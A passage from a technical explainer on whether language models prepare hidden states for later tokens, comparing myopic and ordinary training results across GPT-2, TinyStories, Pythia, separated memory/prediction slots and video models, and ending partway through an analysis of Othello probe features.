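They tested both models on a 100,000-token sample of PG-19, a collection of old books, because its texts are long enough to slide a 64-token window along. Nearly every token then appears at every position in the window, so a difference in loss between positions reflects the amount of context rather than the difficulty of the words there. Both models did much worse on the books than on the web passages they had been trained on, with average losses of 4.67 for the ordinary model and 4.77 for the myopic one. The gap of 0.10 is close to the 0.12 on MS MARCO, which supports the assumption that the change of text doesn't distort the comparison.

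The myopic model's better predictions at early positions are the most direct sign in any of these experiments that the ordinary model sacrifices some next-token accuracy to help later predictions. At the first position, neither model has earlier tokens to draw on, so the ordinary model can be worse there only because its parameters are also used for other computation.

That doesn't conflict with a local bonus of 0.02, which is an average over all positions. The first positions have the most later readers and the last has none, and GPT-2's learned position vectors allow it to behave differently at each. A sacrifice of 0.1 nats at the first 13 positions and none at the other 51 would average out at 0.02. (These figures are only an illustration.)

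But the early lead need not come from preparation in the hidden states. Each model uses the same weights at all 64 positions. If a model can get more out of a long context, training may devote more of those weights to using it, leaving fewer for predicting from two or three tokens. Researchers at OpenAI saw a related effect in 2020. At equal size, models with a window of eight tokens predicted the first eight tokens better than models with a window of 1,024. That result can't separate the two explanations either, because the short-window models had no later positions to prepare for and no long contexts to learn to use.

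The average gap of 0.10 includes the early positions, where the myopic model is ahead, so the gap towards the end of the window must be larger than 0.10. In a sequence of 4,096 tokens, the first 64 positions are less than 2 percent of the total, so the average gap would exceed 0.10 even if the gap levelled off after position 64, and would be higher still if it kept rising. No published run of myopic descent on text goes past 64 tokens, so it is unknown whether the gap levels off or keeps rising.

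### A much larger gap on children's stories

Rofin and colleagues trained small GPT-2-like models on TinyStories, a dataset of children's stories that GPT-4 wrote in simple language. They took 64 tokens from a random starting point in each story and trained ordinary and myopic models with ten random seeds.

The ordinary models reached a loss of 2.53 ± 0.10 and the myopic models 3.29 ± 0.02. Blocking the gradient therefore more than doubles perplexity, from about 12.6 to about 26.8. The gap of 0.76 nats is over six times the gap for GPT-2 and far larger than the variation between seeds.

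They conclude that coherent text generation requires pre-caching. But they measured prediction loss, and a model can predict the next token considerably worse and still write connected sentences. They also found that the myopic models learn simple syntax about as well as the ordinary ones, so most of the 0.76-nat gap comes from something other than simple syntax. Without a bigram baseline for these models, we can't calculate what share of the benefit of context the myopic ones keep.

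The two experiments differ in nearly everything except sequence length:

| | GPT-2 on MS MARCO | Small models on TinyStories |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 4 |
| Size of the hidden state | 768 | 128 |
| Parameters in the layers | 85 million | 0.8 million |
| Training steps | about 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens processed in training | 294 million | 66 million |
| Sequence length | 64 | 64 |
| Ordinary loss | 3.28 | 2.53 |
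| Myopic loss | 3.40 | 3.29 |
| Gap | 0.12 | 0.76 |

The nearly equal myopic losses are a coincidence. Loss per token depends on the text and on how the tokenizer splits it, and both differ here.

### Why the two results disagree

Neither paper varies these conditions one at a time, so every explanation of the disagreement is conjecture. Some are better supported than others.

Rofin and colleagues say they use the stricter gradient cut, which also stops later losses from training the key and value matrices. This should increase the gap, though it's hard to guess by how much.

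In one of the same paper's toy tasks, attention can still work when the gradient is blocked. The model has to find the most common of ten random tokens. In one variant, one set of weights processes the ten tokens and a second set gives the answer. With the gradient blocked, the first set is never trained to make useful keys and values, but the second still answers correctly 96 percent of the time. The task is easy because its vocabulary has only three tokens, so almost any three distinct values are enough to count with. A model of English has to distinguish thousands of tokens, and arbitrary values would probably work much less well.

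Model size could explain why the gap is larger in the smaller model. A position in a four-layer model has few layers in which to compute what earlier positions didn't prepare, while a position in a twelve-layer model has three times as many. But in the other evidence on size, discussed below, the gap grows as models get larger. Size could still be part of the answer if the gap is large in tiny models, shrinks, and then grows again, but nobody has shown such a curve.

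Training for only one thousand steps may exaggerate the gap between the myopic and ordinary models if myopic descent learns more slowly. The training curves show the myopic models well behind from very early on, so the gap doesn't depend on exactly when training stopped, though it might have closed later. Comparing the two GPT-2 models after their first 66 million tokens would partly test this explanation. If they were also far apart at that point, short training would become a strong candidate.

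Myopic descent may also be less stable. When Rofin and colleagues trained models on the board game Othello, the myopic model was much less stable than the ordinary one and never caught up. TinyStories shows no sign of this instability. The final losses of the ten myopic runs were within a few hundredths of a nat of each other, while those of the ordinary runs varied five times as much. Perhaps some ordinary runs had learned a useful circuit by step 1,000 that others still lacked. If so, longer training would have lowered the ordinary runs' average loss and widened the gap between them and the myopic runs.

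*The text.* A children's story keeps returning to a few characters and objects, so much of the remaining uncertainty may be about which of them comes next. Induction heads predict a name from its earlier appearances, and the first half of that mechanism depends on the later-token gradient. Web passages might contain more tokens that a model can guess from the nearest words or from memorised facts. This explanation is plausible, but web passages repeat names as well, and testing it would require training the same model on both texts.

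The difference in how the gradient is blocked seems the best one to test first, because it is the only one that concerns the meaning of "myopic", and training the four-layer model both ways would take little compute. If blocking less of the gradient removed most of the 0.76 nats, the two papers' results would largely agree.

### Larger models

Wu and colleagues suspected that the gap was small because their model was small, so they repeated the comparison with eight sizes of Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. The models ranged from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The dataset of 10 million sequences, again of 64 tokens each, was too small to train the larger models from random weights, so they started from EleutherAI's finished models and continued training each one twice, once ordinarily and once by myopic descent. They took the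 text from the Pile, the collection EleutherAI had originally used to train Pythia.

The gap in loss grows with model size from 70 million parameters upward. The paper plots the losses but doesn't tabulate them. *Distillation of ‘Do language models plan for future tokens’* describes a similar pattern on the benchmarks: LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage) and three sets of questions on science and everyday physics. Wu et al. conclude that pre-caching matters little in small models but is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

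Researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture had reported an effect in the same direction a year earlier, from informal runs with models trained from scratch. Myopia reduced performance only slightly at 117 million parameters and by more as models grew to 1.5 billion. The myopic models therefore had worse scaling laws, meaning that they improved less as parameters were added. The researchers published no figures and warned readers not to treat the result as strong evidence.

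It is impossible to say how closely the two agree in size. "Minimal" at 117 million parameters could well describe a gap like the 0.12 nats at 124 million, but hardly one of 0.76 nats. This is one more reason to think that something particular to the TinyStories experiment made its gap so large.

### Starting from an ordinary model

The biggest weakness of the Pythia comparison is that it starts from models already trained with the full gradient. EleutherAI trained them on about 300 billion tokens, and the myopic runs added 640 million, about 0.2 percent as many. The runs therefore measure how a model performs when it loses the later-token gradient after pretraining, which could make the gap too small or too large.

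The measured effect of blocking the gradient is too small if the myopic model keeps using features from the finished model it started from. The finished model already contains the features that later-token losses trained into it, along with the attention heads that read them. Myopic training stops rewarding those features but removes them only if they interfere with the current prediction. A model trained myopically from the start would never have had them.

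In the two-position example, a myopic run that starts at the ordinary optimum and moves toward the myopic solution covers only 0.07 of the full gap of 0.10 in five steps of size 0.1. Anyone who stopped then would report too small a gap.

In a real network, the comparison can also overstate the gap if it is made while the blocked run is still recovering. Once training no longer protects the features that later positions rely on, small changes can damage them quickly, and the network may take much longer to find another way to make the same predictions. The ordinary run doesn't have this problem because its objective doesn't change. Plotting the gap against the number of training steps would help show whether the final measurement is too small or too large. It is probably too small if the gap is still widening at the end, and too large if the gap is shrinking.

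### Training settings that change with size

At each size, the ordinary and myopic runs used the same settings. These were taken from ordinary training practice, but the best learning rate for myopic descent may be different. The Conjecture researchers avoided this problem by tuning each architecture separately, with a method designed to transfer good settings from small models to large ones.

A less obvious problem is that the settings also differ between sizes. The larger models used smaller batches, so they took many more steps to get through the same data:

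| Pythia models | Learning rate | Sequences per step | Steps | Learning rate × steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M and 31M | 0.0004 | 512 | 19,500 | 7.8 |
| 70M and 160M | 0.00012 | 512 | 19,500 | 2.3 |
| 410M | 0.00012 | 256 | 39,100 | 4.7 |
| 1B and 1.4B | 0.00012 | 128 | 78,100 | 9.4 |
| 2.8B | 0.00008 | 64 | 156,300 | 12.5 |

The learning rates and batch sizes come from Wu and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from those values. With Adam-type optimisers, each step moves a parameter by very roughly the learning rate, so the last column is a crude measure of how far training could move a model from its starting point. It rises more than fivefold from the 70-million-parameter model to the largest one.

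Myopic training may gradually erode the preparation a model inherited. If so, the models that change most during training would lose the most preparation, and these are also the largest models. This alone could make the gap grow with model size. It would also explain why the trend begins only at 70 million parameters, since the two smallest models had a higher learning rate and fall outside the sequence.

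This explanation is speculative. Parameters don't move in a straight line during training, and the same distance may matter less in one network than in another. Training all eight models with the same batch size and learning rate would settle the question. The Conjecture runs are evidence against the explanation, because they started from random weights and so had no earlier training to wear away, yet the harm from blocking the gradient still grew with model size. These runs have no published numbers, but they partly make up for a weakness of the other set, which has a published method but started from already trained weights.

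### What a growing gap would mean

Cutting the text to 64 tokens probably reduces the larger models' gap. EleutherAI trained Pythia on sequences of 2,048 tokens, and a model gains more from storing a fact if it can use it a thousand tokens later than if it never sees more than 64. Larger models also tend to make better use of long contexts. If the gap does grow with size, the growth should therefore look smaller at 64 tokens than it would in normal use.

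The myopia gap may also grow with model size because larger models get more out of context in general, even if they rely on preparation for the same share of what they do. A bigram model's loss can't fall much with size, because a single token provides limited information, while the ordinary loss keeps falling. Among the standard models of Monea and colleagues, the ordinary loss fell from 3.107 at 53 million parameters to 2.458 at 1.678 billion. If the loss without context stayed near 5.33, the benefit of context would rise from 2.22 to 2.87 nats, or by 29 percent. The myopia gap could then grow by 29 percent while the myopic models kept the same share of that benefit. Without bigram baselines for the Pythia models, one can't tell whether their gap grew faster than this.

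Blocking part of the gradient doesn't always raise the loss more in larger models. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) divides the layers into blocks and trains each on its own prediction loss, with no gradient passing between blocks. With four blocks, the loss was 0.132 nats above that of full training at 125 million parameters and 0.112 nats above it at 400 million. Two other designs of the local loss gave smaller gaps, which also shrank with model size, from 0.078 to 0.075 and from 0.074 to 0.062. The comparison covers only two model sizes, but the gap did not grow with scale, so if the Pythia trend is real, it has something to do with the gradient path between positions.

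Monea and colleagues tested an architecture that stores information at one position and predicts at an extra one. They trained all their models from scratch on sequences of 4,096 tokens, and the architecture's advantage over a standard transformer grew from 0.042 nats at the smallest size to 0.068 at the largest. The advantage of a control that has the extra position but still uses it for both jobs grew about as much, from 0.021 to 0.048. Separating the jobs therefore accounts for only about 0.02 nats at every size. The growth seems to come from the additional computation, so it provides no evidence that larger models suffer more from combining the two jobs. It doesn't contradict the Pythia result either, because all of these models trained with the full later-token gradient.

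The largest reported myopic run appears to be a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, which began as an ordinary model. The largest run from random weights is Conjecture's, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest of those with a published loss on text is GPT-2, with 124 million. DeepSeek V3, one of the models that benefit from filler tokens, is much larger, with 671 billion parameters, and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

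## How large the later-token gradient is, and whether the two jobs compete

Wu and colleagues measured the present-token and later-token parts of the gradient in Pythia-410M, using checkpoints that EleutherAI saved during training. The present-token part had the larger norm (the length of the gradient vector) throughout, even though a position's key and value serve every later position that reads them. Wu and colleagues concluded that the effect on the immediate next token dominates training.

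These two claims can both be true, because they count different things.

### How the bookkeeping changes the sizes

When position 50 reads from position 10, Wu and colleagues count the gradient from the loss at 50 to the key and value matrices as part of the present-token gradient, while Monea and colleagues count it as part of the later-token gradient.

The expectation that later losses dominate is about keys and values, which is where the choice of convention matters most. If every position in a 64-token sequence spread its attention evenly, only 7 percent of the attention weight would go from a position to itself. The value matrix would receive its gradient mostly through the other 93 percent, which counts as present under one convention and later under the other. At 2,048 tokens, the length EleutherAI used for Pythia, the self-attention share would be 0.4 percent. (Trained models attend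 to themselves more than this, as Zhai found.)

The norm also covers many parameters besides the key and value matrices, which make up about a sixth of the weights in a standard transformer layer. Some of these other parameters, such as those in the last feed-forward block, receive no later-token gradient. So later losses could dominate the gradient to the keys and values even if the present loss dominated the gradient as a whole.

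The number of terms is also a poor guide to the size of their sum. Suppose 500 later losses each send back a gradient one twentieth as long as the gradient from the present loss. Their sum is 25 times as long as the present gradient if they all point the same way, but only about 1.1 times as long if they point in unrelated directions.

The Pythia measurement shows that, when past hidden states are taken as given, most of the gradient concerns how to read them and predict from them. It doesn't show that keys and values mainly serve the present token. Measuring the same checkpoints under both conventions, one matrix at a time, would show how much of the result depends on the choice of convention.

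### When the two parts conflict

Two gradients of any size can work together or against each other, depending on the angle between them. Let p be the present-token part and s the later-token part. A small step of plain gradient descent moves the parameters by −η(p + s). With the past hidden states fixed, the present-token losses then change by about

−η(‖p‖² + p·s) = −η‖p‖²(1 + r cos φ)

where r is the ratio ‖s‖/‖p‖ and φ is the angle between the two parts. When the cosine is positive, the later-token part also improves present predictions. When it is negative, the later-token part slows their improvement, and researchers then say that the gradients conflict.

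Present predictions actually get worse only if r cos φ is below −1. In Pythia-410M, r was below 1 throughout, so this was impossible at any angle. A small enough step along the full gradient would always have improved present predictions from the given past, at least on the text used for the measurement. (The optimisers that developers use in practice rescale each parameter's step, so this isn't guaranteed for the steps that training really took.)

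Wu and colleagues also plot the cosine during training but don't give a number. A number would need careful interpretation because the total gradient is zero at an optimum of the full objective, so p and s are either both zero or exactly opposite there. In the two-position example from the first section, both parts are −3 at a = 0, so gradient descent on either would increase a. At the optimum, a = 1.2, they are +0.6 and −0.6.

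Any compromise between the two jobs would therefore produce a negative cosine late in training. The negative cosine shows that the jobs compete for the same parameters, but it doesn't measure how much the loss would fall without that competition.

### Angles in video models

Two studies of video generation do report angles. Their models generate video in short segments. For each segment, the network starts from noise and removes it in several steps (denoising). It then runs once more on the finished segment to compute the keys and values that later segments will read. Both jobs use the same weights but run in separate passes.

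Self Forcing, an earlier training method, blocked the gradient at the stored keys and values, much like the stricter of the two cuts for myopic descent. Self Gradient Forcing later restored it. *SGF+* (Su, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradient from writing with the gradient from denoising in a model trained with Self Gradient Forcing. The cosine between them was negative in all 512 pairs, which came from 128 prompts at four noise levels. (The pairs aren't independent, since each prompt appears in four of them.) The angle between the average directions was 104.2° in the attention layers and 106.3° in the feed-forward blocks, or cosines of about −0.25 and −0.28. The paper also found signs of the same conflict in a model with 22 billion parameters.

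Li and Zhu (2026), in *dKV Forcing*, measured a weaker conflict, with cosines between −0.08 and −0.14. After they rescaled the gradients as the Adam optimiser does, the cosine was about −0.22. The gradient from later segments was 1.04 to 1.06 times as long as the one from the current segment. By the formula above, it would slow the improvement of the current segment by 8 to 15 percent under plain gradient descent. (The paper's table and its appendix disagree about which parameters and which trained model these figures describe.)

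The later part is relatively larger here than in Pythia-410M, but some of the difference may be because both video studies count writing as part of the earlier segment's computation.

Su and colleagues also noticed that restoring the gradient made the first frames look worse in a few videos. The first frame has no earlier context, so this resembles the GPT-2 result in which the myopic model predicted better at the first positions.

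### One slot for memory and another for prediction

To find out what the competition costs in a language model, Monea and colleagues gave the two jobs separate places in the sequence. After every input token xᵢ they insert an extra learned token ρᵢ, the same one each time:

x₁, ρ₁, x₂, ρ₂, x₃, ρ₃, …

The model predicts xᵢ₊₁ at ρᵢ, and training applies no loss at the input slots. Each pair shares one position encoding, so the insertion doesn't increase the distances between text tokens.

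The attention mask determines which slots hold long-term memory. Every slot can read all input slots up to its own place in the text, but only recent prediction slots, which in the main experiments means those within the last 64 tokens. With a window of one token, for example, x₃ would read x₁, x₂, x₃ and ρ₂, while ρ₃ would read all of these and itself. Neither could read ρ₁.

The state at an input slot therefore doesn't have to also serve as a prediction, and the state at a prediction slot is useful to later tokens only for a short time. The separation isn't complete, because ρᵢ reads xᵢ, so the input slot contributes to the present prediction, and the next 64 tokens can read the prediction slot. Both slots also use the same weights.

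When the model generates text, it can process the two slots together and discard old prediction slots, so it needs almost no extra memory and runs 6 to 10 percent slower than a standard transformer. Training slows down much more, with each step taking up to twice as long.

### Controls for extra computation and memory

A model with an extra slot per token does nearly twice the computation, which could lower the loss without any separation. The study therefore includes three variants with the same slots and the same number of parameters:

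- *Delayed State* swaps the roles in the mask. Prediction slots stay readable permanently, and input slots disappear after 64 tokens. The slot that predicts must then also hold the long-term memory.
- *2x Memory* keeps both kinds of slot permanently.
- *Reverse SPS* predicts at the input slot and stores long-term memory at the extra one.

Delayed State is the most important of these, since it matches the separated model in computation and stored memory. 2x Memory can read everything the separated model can, plus old prediction slots, which it could in principle learn to ignore. Yet its loss is higher than the separated model's at every size. One possible reason is that later losses train its prediction slots to be useful indefinitely, and another is that attention has twice as many entries to sort through.

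Reverse SPS also separates the two jobs, but it did worse than the main design at every window length Monea and colleagues tried, and much worse with short windows. Separating the jobs is evidently not enough by itself. In this variant the extra computation comes after the prediction, so it can't improve that prediction.

### Losses at five sizes

All models in the main comparison trained on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. The losses below are measured on held-out text, in nats.

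| Parameters | Standard | 2x Memory | Delayed State | Separated | Gain over standard | Gain over Delayed State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53M | 3.107 | 3.073 | 3.086 | 3.065 | 0.042 | 0.021 |
| 131M | 2.858 | 2.829 | 2.829 | 2.810 | 0.048 | 0.019 |
| 379M | 2.648 | 2.610 | 2.611 | 2.591 | 0.058 | 0.020 |
| 831M | 2.537 | 2.495 | 2.491 | 2.470 | 0.067 | 0.021 |
| 1.678B | 2.458 | 2.411 | 2.410 | 2.390 | 0.068 | 0.020 |

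The gain over a standard model grows with model size, but the gain over Delayed State, which does the same amount of computation, doesn't. So these losses aren't clear evidence that the two jobs compete more in larger models.

Each figure comes from a single training run. As a check, Monea and colleagues trained the 131-million-parameter models with three random seeds on 10 billion tokens, and the separated model beat Delayed State by 0.015 nats. Judging from their test statistics, the difference between two single runs varies by roughly 0.004 nats from seed to seed. The gain over Delayed State is probably real, but this variation could hide a slow rise or fall in the gain as models get larger.

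In larger models, a given gain in nats is also harder to match by adding parameters. The loss falls by about 0.19 nats per doubling of parameters between the two smallest standard models, but by only about 0.08 between the two largest. A gain of 0.02 nats is therefore equivalent to about a tenth of a doubling for the smallest models and a quarter for the largest. Part of this difference comes from the fixed training budget, since 20 billion tokens are too few for the largest model.

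The advantage over Delayed State is larger on text from other sources. Averaged over four other collections, it is between 0.05 and 0.10 nats, with no steady trend across model sizes. (This range is from the paper's table; its prose gives 0.06 to 0.07.) Much of the advantage comes from books, where the largest separated model is ahead by 0.24 nats. The advantage is only 0.04 nats on government reports, which are also long, so better long-term memory for long documents may not explain the gain on books.

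The separated design reaches a lower loss than a standard model trained with the same compute only above about 2 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. With less compute, a standard model that is larger or trained on more text reaches a lower loss.

### What the Delayed State comparison leaves out

Delayed State does not fully combine the two jobs. Its input slots make no predictions, and later tokens can read them for 64 tokens, so these slots can specialise in short-term memory. On a text of 64 tokens or fewer, nothing drops out of the window, so Delayed State and the separated model would have identical masks and predict at the same slots. They would be the same model.

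The 0.02 nats therefore measure the benefit of separating prediction from memory that reaches back more than 64 tokens. Any benefit from separating short-term memory is already part of Delayed State's own advantage over a standard model, which does grow with model size. Extra computation probably accounts for most of that growth, but increasing competition between prediction and short-term memory could account for some of it. Training Delayed State with a very short window at all five sizes would help distinguish these causes, but Monea and colleagues varied its window only at 131 million parameters.

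### Gradients by distance

The study also measured where later losses send their gradient. For a slot p at step i, it compares the gradient from the loss k tokens further on with the gradient from the present loss:

r(p, k) = ‖∂ℓᵢ₊ₖ/∂θₚ‖ / ‖∂ℓᵢ/∂θₚ‖

Here θₚ denotes the parameters as used at that slot, excluding the final output matrix. The researchers averaged this ratio over 8,000 slots from 1,000 documents, for distances of up to 512 tokens, and published the results as curves.

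At every distance, the separated model's input slots have a higher ratio than positions in a standard model, and its prediction slots have a lower one. In Delayed State, the prediction slots have a low ratio even though they hold the long-term memory. Beyond 64 tokens, gradient can reach Delayed State's input slots only through other slots, and their ratio falls below that of the separated model's input slots.

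This confirms that the mask routes gradients as intended, but most of the pattern follows from the design. In a standard model, the whole column at a position contributes directly to the present prediction. An input slot in the separated model affects that prediction only through attention, so its present-loss gradient is likely to be smaller. That would raise the ratio even if the gradient from later losses were no larger than in the standard model.

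The curves also show the gradient from each later loss separately. The ratio can be below 1 at every distance even when the combined later-token gradient is larger than the present one, as in the example with 500 losses, so the curves can't settle the question about Pythia-410M either.

To test more directly whether the models use the stored states, Monea and colleagues removed all long-term memory older than 64 tokens after training and measured how much the loss rose. It rose 1.4 to 2.2 times as much in the separated models as in Delayed State, which suggests that they store more useful information for distant tokens. Late in a document, this ratio falls from about 2.0 at the smallest model size to 1.3 at the largest. One would expect it to rise if sharing a slot with prediction harmed long-range memory more in larger models.

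### Why this 0.02 is not the local myopia bonus

GPT-2's local myopia bonus, estimated with the frozen-past model, was also 0.02 nats. The match is a coincidence, because the two experiments relax different constraints.

The local bonus doesn't include any gain from better memory, because the past states still come from the ordinary model. In the separated model, memory can improve too, but one set of weights still does both jobs. The frozen-past experiment instead uses a dedicated network for the present predictions.

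The amount of computation differs too. The frozen-past network uses one column per token, like the GPT-2 model it is compared with. The separated model and Delayed State both use two, and the jobs may compete less with the extra column.

The GPT-2 experiment used sequences of 64 tokens. At that length, the separated model and Delayed State are identical, so the gain from separation would be exactly zero, and a positive local bonus must come from something other than separation.

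Still, both results support the premise that the features most useful for predicting the current token are not always most useful for later ones. The measured drop in performance is small in both cases, though neither experiment captures all of it.

### Separate weights for each job

Monea and colleagues leave open whether giving the two slots separate weights would help further. The video studies tested the equivalent change. Li and Zhu trained a second copy of the network to do only the writing. They also trained a version with fewer extra weights, which adds a small correction to the key and value matrices during writing. The table gives their scores for one-minute videos, averaged over three training runs.

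| Training | Visual appeal | Amount of motion |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient from later segments blocked | 52.7 | 76.5 |
| Gradient restored, shared weights | 56.2 | 38.5 |
| Small correction for writing | 62.8 | 21.8 |
| Separate network for writing | 64.9 | 26.0 |
| Small correction, off in half of training | 59.8 | 71.4 |

Restoring the gradient improves the look of the videos but halves the motion. A separate writing network adds another 8.7 points of visual appeal. The small correction achieves 6.6 of those points with only 0.9 percent more parameters, so the gain doesn't come mainly from a bigger model.

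Some of the gain in visual appeal may come from reduced motion, since a nearly still video is easier to keep attractive. Switching the correction off in a random half of the training passes restored most of the motion, although the amount restored varied enormously between seeds. Among pairs of videos with similar motion, that version scored 4.1 points higher on visual appeal than the version with shared weights.

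Su and colleagues found a smaller improvement when they gave each job its own full set of weights. In one-minute videos generated several frames at a time, visual appeal rose from 65.4 to 66.6, while the amount of motion hardly changed.

It isn't clear how much of this would carry over to text. A video model denoises a noisy segment but writes from a finished one, so its two jobs start from very different inputs. In the separated language model, both slots work from the same clean text, so one set of weights may handle both jobs more easily.

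## Which features later losses create

Myopic descent shows how much worse a whole model predicts without the later-token gradient, but not which information in the hidden states came from that gradient. Rofin and colleagues developed a method for tracing the training signal behind a single feature. They applied it to toy tasks, the board game Othello, and children's stories, and used an approximate version on a 2-billion-parameter language model.

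A feature here is a direction w in the space of hidden states at one layer and position. Its value on a given text is the dot product of w with the hidden state there. For example, if a linear probe can predict the colour of an Othello tile from the hidden state, the probe's weights are such a direction.

A feature is useless for predicting the next token if some optimal predictor doesn't compute it. The same feature can be useless at one position and useful at another. In a board game, for example, a tile's colour may affect which moves are legal at one turn but not at the next. One can check exactly whether a feature is useless in a board game or an artificial task, where the best possible prediction is known, but for English it is a matter of judgement.

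### Three routes for the training signal

Choose one hidden state, at position i and layer k. The gradient can reach the model's parameters by three routes:

- *Direct learning*: the gradient comes from the loss at position i and passes through the chosen hidden state.
- *Pre-caching*: it comes from the loss at a later position, returns through attention and passes through the chosen hidden state.
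- *Circuit sharing*: it never passes through the chosen hidden state, but it still changes what the model computes there, because all positions use the same weights.

(An earlier version of the work, *On the Emergence of "Useless" Features in Next Token Predictors*, had already proposed three mechanisms in 2025.)

A stop-gradient separates the routes. Let ℓⱼ be the ordinary loss at position j, and let ℓ̄ⱼ be the same loss computed with the chosen hidden state detached. The two losses are equal in value, but the gradient of ℓ̄ⱼ lacks every path through that hidden state. The three parts are then

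direct = ∇ℓᵢ − ∇ℓ̄ᵢ

pre-cached = Σ (∇ℓⱼ − ∇ℓ̄ⱼ), summed over later positions j > i

shared = Σ ∇ℓ̄ⱼ, summed over all positions j

The three parts add up to the full gradient. Each −∇ℓ̄ⱼ in the direct and pre-cached parts cancels the matching term in the shared part, which leaves ∇ℓⱼ for position i and every later position. For earlier positions, only the shared part has a term, and it equals ∇ℓⱼ because the causal mask keeps the chosen hidden state from affecting earlier losses.

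The split depends on which hidden state one chooses. In the two-position example from the first section, at a = 1, the three gradients were +1 (first loss to first position), −1 (second loss to second position) and −1 (second loss back to first position). They divide as follows:

| | For the hidden state at position 1 | For the hidden state at position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | +1 | −1 |
| Pre-cached | −1 | 0 |
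| Shared | −1 | +1 − 1 = 0 |
| Total | −1 | −1 |

The gradient from the loss at position 2 to position 1 counts as pre-caching for the hidden state at position 1, but as part of the shared total for the hidden state at position 2. The shared part includes every gradient that bypasses the chosen hidden state, including gradients from later tokens that reach other positions. The direct part can also include off-diagonal terms, which are gradients between different positions. A hidden state above the first layer depends on earlier positions through attention, so the gradient of the loss at position i can pass through it and continue back to them. Removing the pre-cached part for one feature is therefore a much smaller change than myopic descent, which blocks the gradient between every pair of positions.

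### Adding up the influence over training

To find out which part of the gradient built a feature, Rofin and colleagues measure how far the feature still is from its final value. If θ* are the parameters of the finished model and r is the chosen hidden state, the *mismatch* at parameters θ is

R(θ) = ½ (w·r(θ) − w·r(θ*))²

The influence of a gradient component G is the dot product of ∇R with G. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so a positive influence means the component moves the feature towards its final value. With plain gradient descent and small steps, the sum of all three components' influences over training, multiplied by the step size, approximately equals the mismatch at the start.

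We can check this in the two-position example. Suppose training takes a from 1 to its optimum of 1.2 in very small steps. The mismatch for the first hidden state starts at ½ × 0.2² = 0.020. Over the run, the direct component contributes −0.044, the pre-cached component +0.032 and the shared component +0.032, which add up to the initial mismatch of 0.020. The first position's own loss pushed a away from 1.2 throughout, but the second loss moved it there through the pre-cached and shared components.

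This calculation requires the finished model, so Rofin and colleagues train each model twice. After the first run, they fit the probes that define the features. They then start again from the same initial weights, with the same data in the same order, and compute the three influences at every batch. (Saving every gradient component during the first run would avoid the repeat but take far too much disk space.)

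The models train with Adam, and applying Adam to the three components separately would produce steps that don't add up to the real one. So the researchers keep a separate running average for each component, but rescale all three by the factor that Adam computes from the full gradient, which makes the parts sum exactly. Their formula for Adam has the opposite sign from the one for plain gradient descent, but positive values in the reported results still mean a push towards the final feature.

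An influence describes the route that one training run took. Without that route, another component might still have built the feature, but more slowly. Rofin et al. therefore also train models with one of the routes blocked.

### Features that survive myopic descent

Because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, learning a feature that improves next-token prediction at one position can lead the model to compute it at others, including positions where it helps only with later predictions. This can still happen under myopic descent, which blocks the gradient from later losses to earlier positions.

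Wu and colleagues' definition of tied myopia also allows this, because it sums the present losses over all positions. Only features that help no present prediction at any position, like the sines in the synthetic task, lose their whole training signal.

GPT-2's small myopia gap can't distinguish breadcrumbs from circuit sharing, though Wu et al. took it as support for breadcrumbs. The gap measures what later losses add, so a feature that is useless now but useful later would also leave it small if the model had learned that feature from other positions.

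To block circuit sharing, Rofin and colleagues use one set of weights up to a chosen position and another set after it. The second set can still read the keys and values that the first set computed. If training is also myopic, nothing after the chosen position affects the first set. Splitting the weights this way works well when a feature is useful in only one half of the sequence. In ordinary text, a feature helps at positions scattered throughout the sequence, so each set of weights could learn it from its own half.

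### Majority and Conditioned Majority

In the Majority task, the model reads ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, followed by ten copies of whichever token was most frequent. If several tokens tie, the second half is a random mix of them. A single attention head that spreads its attention evenly can find the answer. The feature of interest is the most frequent token so far, which doesn't help with next-token prediction until the tenth token, where the model predicts the start of the second half.

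In the Conditioned Majority task, the second half repeats the token that most often followed "A". The feature is whether the preceding token is "A". A model needs one attention layer to mark the positions right after "A" and another to find them.

Rofin and colleagues trained two-layer models on both tasks with ten random seeds. The table shows accuracy on the first token of the second half.

| | Ordinary, tied weights | Ordinary, separate weights | Myopic, tied weights | Myopic, separate weights |
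|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Conditioned Majority | 99% | 100% | 76% | 76% |

Without pre-caching, the models don't learn the two-layer circuit. Their 76 percent accuracy is still well above a random guess among three tokens. A token that is common in the first half is also more likely to have followed "A" often, so a model can do fairly well just by counting how often each token appears there.

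During the first half, probes detected both features least reliably in the models with neither pre-caching nor circuit sharing. Restoring either one made the features easier to detect. For Majority, this supports the point about myopic descent, because a myopic model with tied weights learns a feature at positions where it is useful and also represents it at earlier positions, where it is not yet useful.

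The influence measurements mostly agree. In Majority, the shared component dominates during the first half, and the pattern flips at the tenth token, where the prediction first depends on the feature. Conditioned Majority is the textbook case of pre-caching, which clearly builds the feature there when the two halves have separate weights. With tied weights, which standard transformers use, there is no clear pattern. Rofin and colleagues suspect that the tied model learned a less robust shortcut, possibly because of gradients from the second half.

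### Othello squares that don't affect legal moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on an 8 × 8 board and capture opposing tiles by trapping them in a line between two of their own. Researchers train transformers on lists of moves, then test whether the hidden states represent the board, which is never part of the input.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took models that already predicted legal moves well and trained them further to output the board. The models often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true one. When the researchers trained the models on small sets of arbitrary labels for boards, all five architectures they tested treated different boards more alike if those boards allowed the same moves.

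Rofin and colleagues attribute this to the missing direct gradient. They count an occupied square as useful at a given turn if flipping its tile would change the set of legal moves. A useless square gets no training signal from the immediate loss, but it can still get one from later moves and from other positions in the games. Circuit sharing should work well here, because a square that doesn't affect the legal moves at this turn may affect them at many others, and the same weights track it throughout.

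They trained a six-layer model on about 5 million random games. Probes decoded the useful squares better than the useless ones at every layer, and the difference grew with depth. Squares that affect legal moves might simply be easier to track, so the researchers also measured influence for the 16 central squares at every fourth move. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the totals over training, in units that are meaningful only for comparison.

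| Component | Squares that affect legal moves | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
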